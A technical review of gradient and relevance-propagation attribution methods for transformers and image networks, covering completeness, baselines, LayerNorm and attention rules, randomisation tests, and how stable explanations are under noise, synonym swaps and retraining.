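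Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input x and its output for a baseline input x′. This property is called completeness. In practice, software approximates the method's integral with a limited number of steps, so the sum can be off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the sum and take more steps if it is too far off.

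Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective.

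For text, the 768 numbers for each token must also be combined into one score, and this can break completeness. In the deletion test of Zafar and colleagues, integrated gradients on BERT and SST-2 needed only 38% of the tokens when each token's score was the length of its vector of scores. It needed 71%, which is worse than random, when they multiplied and added as in gradient times input. Lengths don't add up to the output, so the version that performed well lacks completeness, the property that motivated the method.

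### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explains a difference from the baseline, so a different baseline gives different scores. For the review with both "tedious" and "dull", three baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the baseline already contains the first word, and adding the second changes nothing. All three rows are correct, but they measure different things.

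Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its baseline. Suppose a model returns its input, which is 1. The gradient is 1, and so is gradient times input. Now suppose the software stores every input with 10 added, and the model first subtracts 10. The output and the gradient stay the same, but gradient times input is now 11. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Kindermans and colleagues in which several attribution methods gave different results after a harmless shift of this kind.

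In image recognition, a common baseline is a black image. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an embedding of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with embeddings close to zero. They admitted, however, that no valid input corresponds to the zero vector. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings as alternatives for RoBERTa. Zafar and colleagues used the "unknown" token.

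The mask token is a well-justified baseline for models such as BERT, which learn during training to treat it as a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason, and argues that models which generate text from left to right have no equivalent because they never learned to read zeros or padding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that integrated gradients from a zero baseline performed poorly on language models. The scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens and then fell roughly exponentially, which the paper attributes to attention sinks. However, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of three gradient methods, both for language models and for models that also process images. The evidence doesn't settle which baseline to use for generative models, so an integrated gradients heatmap is hard to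 interpret unless its baseline is known.

### Relevance propagation, and why LayerNorm cancels the scores

LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each of those shares among the numbers in the layer below that, until it reaches the input. For an ordinary linear layer, input i gets a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj) R_j

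If a number in the upper layer has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they get 4 and 2. The rule is conservative, meaning that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. (Software adds a small constant to the denominator, since positive and negative contributions could otherwise cancel and cause a division by zero.)

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, pointed out that gradient times input is a kind of relevance propagation that uses ordinary derivatives as its rules. This let them check whether each part of a transformer preserves total relevance, and they found that attention heads and LayerNorm do not.

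LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's vector x and divides by its standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero, so it can be ignored for now. If someone multiplies every number in x by the same positive factor c, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by c, and y stays the same. In BERT the residual connection joins before LayerNorm, so later layers receive x only through y, and the score cannot change either:

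S(cx) = S(x)

The right side does not depend on c, so the derivative of the left side with respect to c must be zero. By the chain rule, at c = 1,

Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i = 0

Gradient times input can be added up over a token's vector to give the token's total relevance. At the input to layer normalization, individual entries can have large scores, but the positive and negative scores cancel, however much the token contributed to the output. With the small constant ε included in the normalization, a fraction ε / (var(x) + ε) of the relevance remains, which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶.

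We can show the effect with a vector of two numbers, leaving out the subtraction of the mean. Let S = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²). With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, S = 3/5 = 0.6. The derivatives of S with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of 0.6.

Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the divisor as a constant. In the example, S becomes x₁/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up correctly. But setting x₂ to 0 would raise S from 0.6 to 1, so its score of 0 misses a real effect. Unmodified gradient times input gave x₂ a score of −0.384, close to the actual difference of −0.4.

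In an attention head, gradient times input counts both a token's contribution to the weighted sum and its influence on the attention weights, so the tokens' relevances generally do not add up to the relevance of the head's output. The difference depends on how strongly the attention scores vary together with the tokens' vectors, so some heads get too much relevance and others too little. Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants. If a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values of 2 and −2, its output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For every unit of output relevance, the first token then gets 1.5, the second gets −0.5, and the query gets none.

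Both changes are easy to program. Calling `detach()` on the attention weights and the divisor prevents the software from calculating derivatives through them, and gradient times input is then computed as usual. On SST-2 this took 0.012 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified method.

To test the changes, Ali and colleagues replaced every token with "unknown", then restored the original tokens from highest to lowest score. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, where higher is better. The models were transformers with embeddings taken from BERT.

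| Method | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant LayerNorm divisor only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from LayerNorm. Holding only the attention weights constant helped a little on SST-2, slightly hurt on IMDb, and helped more on some other datasets.

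Ali and colleagues also applied the method to a public DistilBERT sentiment model to look for bias. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed the score most strongly towards "positive", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards "negative". The researchers found no consistent difference between male and female names.

### AttnLRP

Treating attention weights as constants leaves out the reasons a head attended to one token and not another. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore let relevance flow through the weights as well. When a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's relevance. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax to the query and the key. For a softmax with inputs z_i and outputs a_i, the rule is

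R(z_i) = z_i × (R(a_i) − a_i Σ_k R(a_k))

This rule deliberately gives up strict conservation. A softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. The rule leaves that part unassigned. For LayerNorm, AttnLRP keeps the constant divisor. The whole calculation can be written as the input times a modified gradient (*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, 2026) and needs only one backward pass.

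The table compares the methods on larger models. The first three columns show the gap between the curve from removing the least relevant tokens first and the curve from removing the most relevant first, and a larger gap is better. The last two columns show how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a question about a text, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

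| Method | ViT-B-16, images | Llama 2-7B, IMDb | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP with the rules of Ali and colleagues | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
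| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP was best or tied for best on every test. Gradient times input had beaten gradient-weighted attention in the models of Ali and colleagues, but it did far worse in these models. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients of deep networks. Integrated gradients did better than gradient times input on four tests, but barely better than random on Flan-T5, where random scores reached 0.03.

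Most of the large gain on images comes from a different rule for linear layers, not from the handling of attention. Achtibat and colleagues used this rule for the image model to reduce noise. When they added it to Ali and colleagues' method, that method's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP. On Mixtral the new rules seem to matter much more, perhaps because that model also uses a softmax to choose between groups of feed-forward networks.

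*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a flaw in the equal split: it can give different explanations for two programs that always produce the same output. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the inputs relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this flaw because they depend only on the function that the program computes, a property called implementation invariance.

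In ordinary attention, the softmax fixes the order of multiplication, so You et al. trained a small attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits and ran it with the multiplications in both orders. The AttnLRP scores from the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79.

They also compared several methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT. On SST film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for the rules of Ali and colleagues, 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for rollout and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On IMDb, the two LRP methods scored about the same (0.26 and 0.25). The low SST correlation is weak evidence against AttnLRP, because leave-one-out is a questionable standard. In the example of "tedious" and "dull", it gives both words zero. When You and colleagues measured the gap between the two removal curves instead, AttnLRP did slightly better than the older rules on SST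 (0.83 against 0.79) and slightly worse on IMDb (6.36 against 6.75). Leave-one-out scored only 3.14 on IMDb.

Later comparisons also found small differences between the two sets of rules. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found a slight advantage for AttnLRP on 60 mistakes by language models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies models of gene activity, found that LRP was more faithful than integrated gradients, gradient times input and rollout. In one model, switching between the two rules for attention hardly changed the ranking of genes (a correlation of 0.999 within the same cell).

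AttnLRP also performed well on a newer language model, Llama 3.1-8B. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of a text. AttnLRP scored 0.565, against 0.147 for rollout and 0.315 for AtMan. Their own method, which multiplies the strongest attention weights across layers and needs no gradients, scored 0.601.

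*Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignore the encoding of each token's position, so they cannot show that a word mattered because of its position.

### Randomisation tests

Randomisation tests change the model and keep the input fixed, whereas removal tests change only the input. In the best-known version, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed for image networks in 2018, the tester replaces trained weights with random numbers and recalculates the attributions. If the attributions barely change, they cannot reflect what those weights had learned.

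*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one variant of LRP failed a randomization test on VGG16, an image network. The method ranked the pixels in almost the same order before and after the weights in the last three layers were randomized, with a correlation of about 1.00. Its heatmaps may well follow the outlines of objects, but they show nothing about how those three layers arrive at a label.

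*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that passing such a test is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. A method that used the model's weights to generate meaningless scores would also pass.

Zafar and colleagues ran two randomisation tests on text transformers, using 16 combinations of four pretrained models (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets. Each classifier was a pretrained transformer with a small classification head, the layers that turn the transformer's output into a label. In the first test, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the head's random starting weights. In the second, they compared a trained classifier with a copy whose head had random weights.

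For each text, they took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Identical lists give 100%, and unrelated rankings would give about 14%. In one SST-2 review, which both trained classifiers labelled positive, the first explanation highlighted "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", while the second highlighted "heart", "suspense" and parts of "deftly". The two lists shared only "at" and "yarn", an overlap of 20%. The table shows averages over all 16 combinations.

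| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained head and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Zafar and colleagues compared explanations from two trained classifiers, using only texts that both classifiers labelled the same way. The classifiers agreed on between 88% and 98% of texts, so the researchers described them as almost functionally equivalent and expected their explanations to match. But agreeing on labels is much weaker than computing the same function. Plain gradients and integrated gradients are always identical for identical functions, so the difference in explanations proves that the classifiers computed different functions.

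Suppose one classifier looks only for "tedious" and another only for "dull". They agree on every review that contains both words or neither. Their explanations for a review with both words have nothing in common, but both are right. This could easily happen in practice because reviews often contain several words that point to the same label, as Zafar and colleagues mention. The failed test does show that an explanation is specific to one trained model. A company that retrains its classifier cannot assume that the old explanations still apply, even if accuracy and most predictions stay the same.

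The second test is more worrying for the plain gradient. Its top tokens for a trained classifier overlapped as much with those for a classifier with a random head as with those for another trained classifier. This suggests that the length of the gradient contains little information about what the head learned for the task. The gradient also passes through the pretrained transformer, which was not randomized, so a token to which the transformer is very sensitive may get a long gradient whatever the head does. The result therefore does not show that the gradient ignores the model. Testing that would require random weights in the transformer as well, an experiment that Zafar and colleagues left for future work. SHAP did much better, since its explanations changed far more when the head was random.

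Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that the explanations beat random scores in the deletion test even when the classifier's head had random weights. With BERT on SST-2, changing such a classifier's label required deleting 42% of the tokens when they were ranked by the plain gradient, 26% when ranked by SHAP, and 49% in random order. Calling this a failure seems to misread the result, because a classifier with a random head still responds to some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them. However, a good deletion score is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything sensible, so they are right to recommend reporting an untrained model's score alongside it.

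## How much do gradient attributions change when the input changes slightly?

A stability test makes a small change to the input and keeps the model fixed, whereas a randomisation test changes the model. The result depends heavily on which input change the tester chooses. Adding random noise to every pixel shows how much an explanation changes when the noise isn't chosen to affect it. Natural changes, such as two people wording the same question differently, show how much instability users will meet in practice. To estimate the worst case, researchers search by computer for the input change that alters the explanation most within set limits.

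The worst case matters when someone has a reason to mislead. A doctor might use a heatmap to choose where to take a biopsy, and Ghorbani and colleagues warn that an adversary could shift the heatmap without changing the diagnosis. But we can learn little about ordinary use from one bad change among an enormous number of harmless ones.

### Noise and searched changes in photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the first such search in 2017 and published it at a conference in 2019. They tested SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network (the kind of image network that came before ViT), on 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They explained each prediction with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that passes back differences from a reference image. The search was to

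maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i and the same predicted label

where I(x) is the heatmap for image x, scaled so that its scores sum to 1, δ is the change to the image, and D measures how far the two heatmaps differ. The limit ε caps the change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no value changes by more than about 3% of the range, which people can hardly see.

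For comparison, randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The heatmaps before and after this noise were still clearly related, because an image for SqueezeNet has roughly 50,000 pixels and two unrelated heatmaps would share only about 2% of their top 1,000. The changes found by search lowered both the overlap and the rank correlation much further, while the label stayed the same and the confidence barely changed. Heatmaps from integrated gradients also changed, though they were the hardest of the three to alter.

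Ghorbani and colleagues searched for input changes that would reduce the importance of the top pixels, and for others that would shift the heatmap's centre of mass. The two searches had similar effects on overlap and rank correlation, but shifting the centre changed the heatmaps more visibly. They also searched for changes that would concentrate the importance in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this moved the focus of all three heatmaps to a cloud above the truck. They give no average for this third search because each photograph needs its own target region, so the truck example doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

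These findings extend beyond SqueezeNet. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) ran similar searches on the larger ResNet-50 and found that plain and integrated gradients were less stable than smoothed variants on most measures. Ghorbani and colleagues found that heatmaps changed less on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller photographs, than on ImageNet. They attribute this to the smaller number of input values.

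### Did the heatmap move, or only its pixels?

The 30% figure for random noise overstates the visible change in the heatmaps. If the top three pixels in a row are numbers 10, 20 and 30, and noise shifts them to 11, 21 and 31, the overlap is zero, but a person would see the same heatmap. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise rearranged small areas of the heatmaps but did not substantially change their overall shape.

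Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that random noise can look as damaging as a deliberate search for harmful input changes when top-k overlap is the measure. They therefore also counted a top pixel as preserved if one of the new top pixels was directly beside it, including diagonally. They tested this with integrated gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small pictures of digits and clothes. After a search for input changes that displace the top pixels, agreement was near 40% by top-k overlap and above 90% by the new measure.

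Counting direct neighbours as matches is too generous for pictures this small. Each has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and Kamath and colleagues compared the top 100. About 70% of the picture would be covered by 100 randomly placed pixels and their direct neighbours, so much of the agreement above 90% could arise by chance. In one photograph of a flower, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped by 14% after a search. Counting direct neighbours raised this to 25% or 37%, depending on which of the two heatmaps one starts from. Many of the top pixels had therefore moved more than one pixel, although Kamath and colleagues note that the changes in their flower examples stayed within the object.

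Random noise would probably not mislead someone who concludes from the heatmap only that the network used the dog and not the grass, but it could easily mislead someone who draws conclusions from individual pixels or fine lines.

### The same label with a different score

Even for images, an unchanged label does not guarantee that the model's output stays nearly the same. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise to one image. The model mislabeled about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel value, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. The copies that kept their label may have been close to being mislabeled too.

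Kiourti and colleagues call two images similar only if they have the same label and their raw scores for that label differ by no more than a limit δ. They trained a separate generative network for each image to produce similar variants. The condition is sensible, but they applied it loosely, allowing the variants they show to differ by up to 5 in the raw score. A difference of 5 multiplies the odds of the label by about 150 if the other labels' scores stay the same.

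One study tested eight attribution methods on convolutional networks for digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. Its measure ranked the methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients last for a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for one with 56.9%. A ranking that doesn't depend on the network's quality is useful for judging explanation methods rather than networks.

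Integrated gradients had low stability in these tests, although it had been the most stable method in the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues. One possible reason is that Kiourti and colleagues measure instability as the plain distance between two heatmaps, which grows with the size of the scores. A method with larger scores can therefore look less stable even if its pattern changes no more than another method's. Ghorbani and colleagues compared ranks, which do not depend on size, and *FRInGe* (2026) removes the effect of size by rescaling each heatmap to length 1 before measuring the distance. Whether integrated gradients counts as stable depends partly on the measure. It also had higher fidelity in the tests of Kiourti and colleagues, meaning that its scores corresponded better to the effect of removing pixels, so its lower stability did not mean that it described the networks badly.

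*FRInGe* also reports a score called "Max Sensitivity", which is the largest change among ten random perturbations. The name could lead readers to mistake it for a worst-case result, but the paper states that it does not bound the worst case. A search through the same small neighbourhood might find a much larger change.

### Synonyms in film reviews

Text has no equivalent of faint noise, so Sinha and colleagues replaced words with synonyms. They kept only new sentences that received the same label, and compared the integrated gradients scores before and after. They left out one word at a time to find which words mattered most to the prediction, and replaced those first. The "selected" results use the synonym that changed the explanation most, while the "random" results use a suitable synonym picked at random. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for 500 sentences from SST-2.

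| Share of words changed | DistilBERT, selected | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, selected | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

In a sentence of 20 words, a correlation of 0.80 means a word typically moves up or down the ranking by three or four places, and 0.65 means about five. In the first row, the correlation for DistilBERT falls by 0.35 from a perfect 1. Random synonyms account for 0.20 of that fall, and selecting the worst synonym adds the other 0.15. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the first-row figures for DistilBERT were 0.81 for selected synonyms and 0.86 for random ones.

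The difference between selected and random synonyms is even smaller among the highest-scoring words. With up to 10% of words changed, DistilBERT's top-scoring half kept 77% of its words for selected synonyms and 81% for random ones. Two unrelated rankings would share about half. So in this experiment, the search changed the attributions only moderately more than random substitution did, unlike the searches on photographs. Part of the reason may be that each word has only a few dozen synonyms to try, while an image's pixel values can be changed slightly in an enormous number of ways.

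The results also depended on the aim of the search. Sinha and colleagues tried a second version that chose synonyms by how far they moved the explanation's centre along the sentence. For DistilBERT, this gave a correlation of 0.78 in the first row, only slightly below the 0.80 for random synonyms. Anyone who ran only this search might conclude that deliberately chosen synonyms do no more harm than random ones.

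The rows of the table are not fully comparable because they contain sentences of different lengths. Changing one word in a sentence of fewer than ten words changes more than 10% of it, so these sentences appear only in the lower rows. A few swapped ranks also affect the correlation more in a short sentence than in a long one. Some of the drop in correlation from row to row may therefore come from sentence length rather than the number of replaced words.

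### How much of the change is instability?

The correlation of 0.80 is not a measure of what a typical edit does because, although the synonyms were random, Sinha and colleagues still replaced important words first. Replacing "tedious" is likely to affect an explanation more than replacing a word the model hardly uses. But they also set negative correlations to zero, which may have raised the averages, especially for the selected synonyms if these produced more reversed rankings.

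The synonyms also differ in meaning. A "tedious" film is boring and an "exasperating" one is annoying, and the two aren't equally bad. If the model treats the two words differently, a faithful explanation has to change. The new sentences were also less natural. Sinha and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. For SST-2, the average perplexity was 131 for the original sentences and 287 for those selected for DistilBERT. A classifier may well process a strange sentence differently from an ordinary one.

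The model's confidence also fell, from 0.98 to 0.57 over three replacements in "a sometimes tedious film", which was a larger drop than usual. On average, DistilBERT's confidence on SST-2 was 0.97 for the original sentences, 0.95 after one replacement and 0.82 after four. Some of the lower correlations in the table are therefore between explanations of noticeably different outputs.

RoBERTa is the best evidence that falling confidence doesn't fully explain these changes. Its average confidence was still 0.98 after four replacements, yet its correlations in the first row were practically the same as DistilBERT's. A steady average could hide changes in individual sentences, but falling confidence probably doesn't explain most of RoBERTa's result. The change of wording itself changed the explanations. Whether the explanation method or the model is responsible for that is a separate question.

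### Measuring how similar the new text is

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a larger experiment and also scored how similar each new text was to the original. They used five datasets and six kinds of network, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their random comparison picks both the word and its synonym at random, which makes it closer to neutral. They measured agreement mainly with the Pearson correlation, which compares the attribution scores themselves and not only their order.

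The replacements found by search lowered the correlation significantly more than random ones did for every dataset, network and explanation method. For plain and integrated gradients, no type of network was clearly more stable than the others, so moving from recurrent networks to transformers did not solve the instability.

Ivankay and colleagues also randomized the choice of words and the choice of synonyms separately. Picking the words at random weakened the search slightly, but picking the synonyms at random left it only a little better than a fully random change. They show this for two recurrent networks. If this also holds for transformers, the selected results of Sinha and colleagues depend more on choosing the worst synonym than on replacing important words first.

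Texts found for one network and explanation method also changed the explanations of other networks and methods, more than random replacements did but much less than texts found for the network being tested. This suggests that some of the replacements disrupt any classifier, perhaps because the words are odd in context.

Ivankay and colleagues scored similarity with a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity was above 0.7 in most cases, where 1 would mean the same direction. Their examples show why these scores need checking. In a positive review of a horror film, they replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The confidence stayed at 0.99 and the correlation fell below 0.2. This is good evidence of instability, despite the clumsy wording. But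 in a news article about Romania and the US military, they replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different politician. An explanation need not stay the same when the facts in the text change.

Such replacements were common. In IMDb film reviews, the search most often replaced "movie" with "cinematographic" and "great" with "whopping". In AG News, the most common replacement for "reuters" was "goldman". The synonyms came from a list of word vectors that did not account for the rest of the sentence.

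### Dividing by the size of the edit

A large change in an explanation is more troubling if the edit was tiny. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divided the change in the explanation by the change in the text, a measure inspired by the Lipschitz constant:

k = max [(1 − r) / 2] / [1 − s]

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the two explanations, s is the similarity of the two texts (from 0 to 1), and the maximum is over nearby texts with the same label. A higher k means lower stability. The table shows two rewordings of "press the delete key", which a classifier labelled as negative.

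| New text | Text similarity | Correlation of explanations | Reported k |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit the delete key | 0.98 | −0.05 | 30 |
| newspaper the delete key | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.1 |

The confidence was 0.99 for the original and 0.95 for both new versions. Dividing by the size of the edit makes sense here because "hit" is a natural replacement and "newspaper" is nonsense. The "hit" example gets a much higher k and is much better evidence that the explanation is unstable.

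The ratio becomes unreliable when the two texts are almost identical, because the denominator is then close to zero. With the rounded figures for "hit", k is 0.525 / 0.02, or about 26. But the similarity score, which comes from another neural network, is rounded to 0.98 and could be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, so k could be anywhere from 21 to 35.

That network also makes mistakes. In a headline about American football, "ben vs. the streak" became "ben vs. the steelers", which changes a winning run into a team, and "week" became "playoffs", yet the similarity was still 0.97. In an article about Intel chips, changing a few words raised the confidence from 0.78 to 0.95. A rise this large is also a change in the output that the explanation has to account for, although authors usually worry about a fall.

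Ivankay and colleagues used a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. For most combinations of network, explanation method and dataset, this search gave values of k that were 30% to 50% higher than the search from *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* when they measured text distance with sentence encoders, and 50% to 150% higher when they used perplexity. The new search changed the explanations more and kept the texts closer to the originals.

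So the older search had not found the worst case, and there is no reason to think the newer one has. Trying every possible text would take too much computation, so a search can only give a lower bound on how unstable an explanation is and cannot prove that it is stable. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) similarly notes that earlier methods for training more stable image networks came with no guarantee covering every permitted change.

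### Ordinary rewording

Replacing words with synonyms, whether chosen at random or by search, doesn't show how attributions change when a person rewords the same thought. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) also considers misspellings and missing words, which are mistakes people do make. But the paper looks for adversarial examples, so it too is about how attributions can change rather than how they usually do.

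Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, set out to measure how stable explanations are under paraphrase. They used SHAP rather than gradients, so their results are only indirect evidence about gradient attributions. Their paraphrases are also modest edits that give each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym from the WordNet dictionary and keep the word order the same.

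The measure is the average cosine similarity between the explanations of different texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. For BERT on the SST-2 test sentences, the average was 0.110 for the original texts and 0.095 for the paraphrased ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For RoBERTa, the average fell from 0.200 to 0.179.

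This does not measure how much the explanation of any one text changed, because Sakib and colleagues never compare a text with its own paraphrase. If paraphrasing reversed the sign of every score in every text, each word that had supported the label would now count against it. But all pairs of texts would be exactly as similar as before, so the average would stay the same.

The low starting value is also unsurprising, because the score compares the first token of one review with the first token of another, the second with the second, and so on. If the decisive word is third in one review and tenth in another, two sensible explanations will look different. The fall from 0.110 to 0.095 suggests that the synonyms had some effect on the explanations, but it doesn't establish whether a user would notice.

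A better test would be to collect several ways people express the same thing, keep those for which the model gives nearly the same output, and compare their explanations directly. But rank correlation requires both explanations to rank the same features, and there is no clear word-to-word match between phrases like "a sometimes tedious film" and "this drags in places". Ivankay and colleagues ruled out insertions and deletions for this reason, and Sinha and colleagues also replaced words one for one. Comparing whole phrases or sentences would avoid the problem but give less detail. For generative models, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that the rankings from its own attribution method stayed similar on average when the prompt changed, with modest variation under paraphrase.

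## How much do attention maps change with noise, new wording or retraining?

A gradient can change sharply even when the values a network computes in its forward pass hardly change. An attention weight is one of those values, so when it changes, the model has mixed its tokens' vectors in different proportions. The prediction may stay the same, because different weights often lead to the same output, as Jain and Wallace found in recurrent networks.

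Much of the evidence on the stability of attention maps comes from a single attention layer added to another network, and less comes from the heads inside a transformer.

### One attention layer under noise, synonyms and new seeds

In *SEAT*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary attention before proposing a more stable substitute. They classified film reviews and tweets with a simple recurrent network, a BiLSTM and BERT. To each they added one attention layer that gives each word a single weight, as in the 2019 experiments. The maps show only this added layer, so even the BERT results don't describe BERT's own 144 heads, although BERT produced the vectors that the layer weighs.

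One test added random noise to the embedding of one token. Another, run only on BERT, replaced one, two or three randomly chosen words with their closest synonyms. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the attention weights before and after each change. For scale, JSD is about 0.02 if two words swap weights of 0.6 and 0.4, about 0.31 if they swap 0.87 and 0.13, and at most 0.69.

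| Network and change | Emotion tweets | SST | Hate tweets | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, noise 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent network, noise 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| BiLSTM, noise 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.009 |
| BiLSTM, noise 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.022 |
| BERT, noise 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| BERT, noise 0.05 | 0.193 | 0.008 | 0.193 | 0.042 |
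| BERT, one synonym | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.491 | 0.585 |
| BERT, three synonyms | 0.618 | 0.326 | 0.387 | 0.564 |

Faint noise barely changed the attention weights. Stronger noise changed them a lot for some combinations of network and dataset and hardly at all for others. Replacing a single word with a synonym seems to have moved most of the attention to different words, which would make this layer very unstable under rewording.

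The synonym figures are open to doubt, however. Oddly, three replacements changed the weights no more than one did. Hu and colleagues also print an example in which "This film is just plain horrible" becomes "This movie is just plain terrible". The JSD there is only 0.012, far below the averages in the table. Ordinary attention fails in this example because the model switches from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive instead. The averages include such cases, so they do not measure instability alone.

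Other numbers in the paper conflict. For BERT on SST with noise of 0.01, one table gives a JSD of 0.004 and another gives 0.140. The paper measures changes in the prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the labels' probabilities. This distance cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values from about 2 to 28 for ordinary attention. The results are best read as rough signs of where attention changed more and where it changed less.

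When the simple recurrent network was retrained from different random seeds, its attention weights for some texts in SST and the hate-speech tweets differed a lot from those of a base copy. The study reports only one such example for BERT, not a comparison across a dataset. In that example, a new seed gave a JSD of 0.008 and lowered the confidence from 99.9% to 97.9%.

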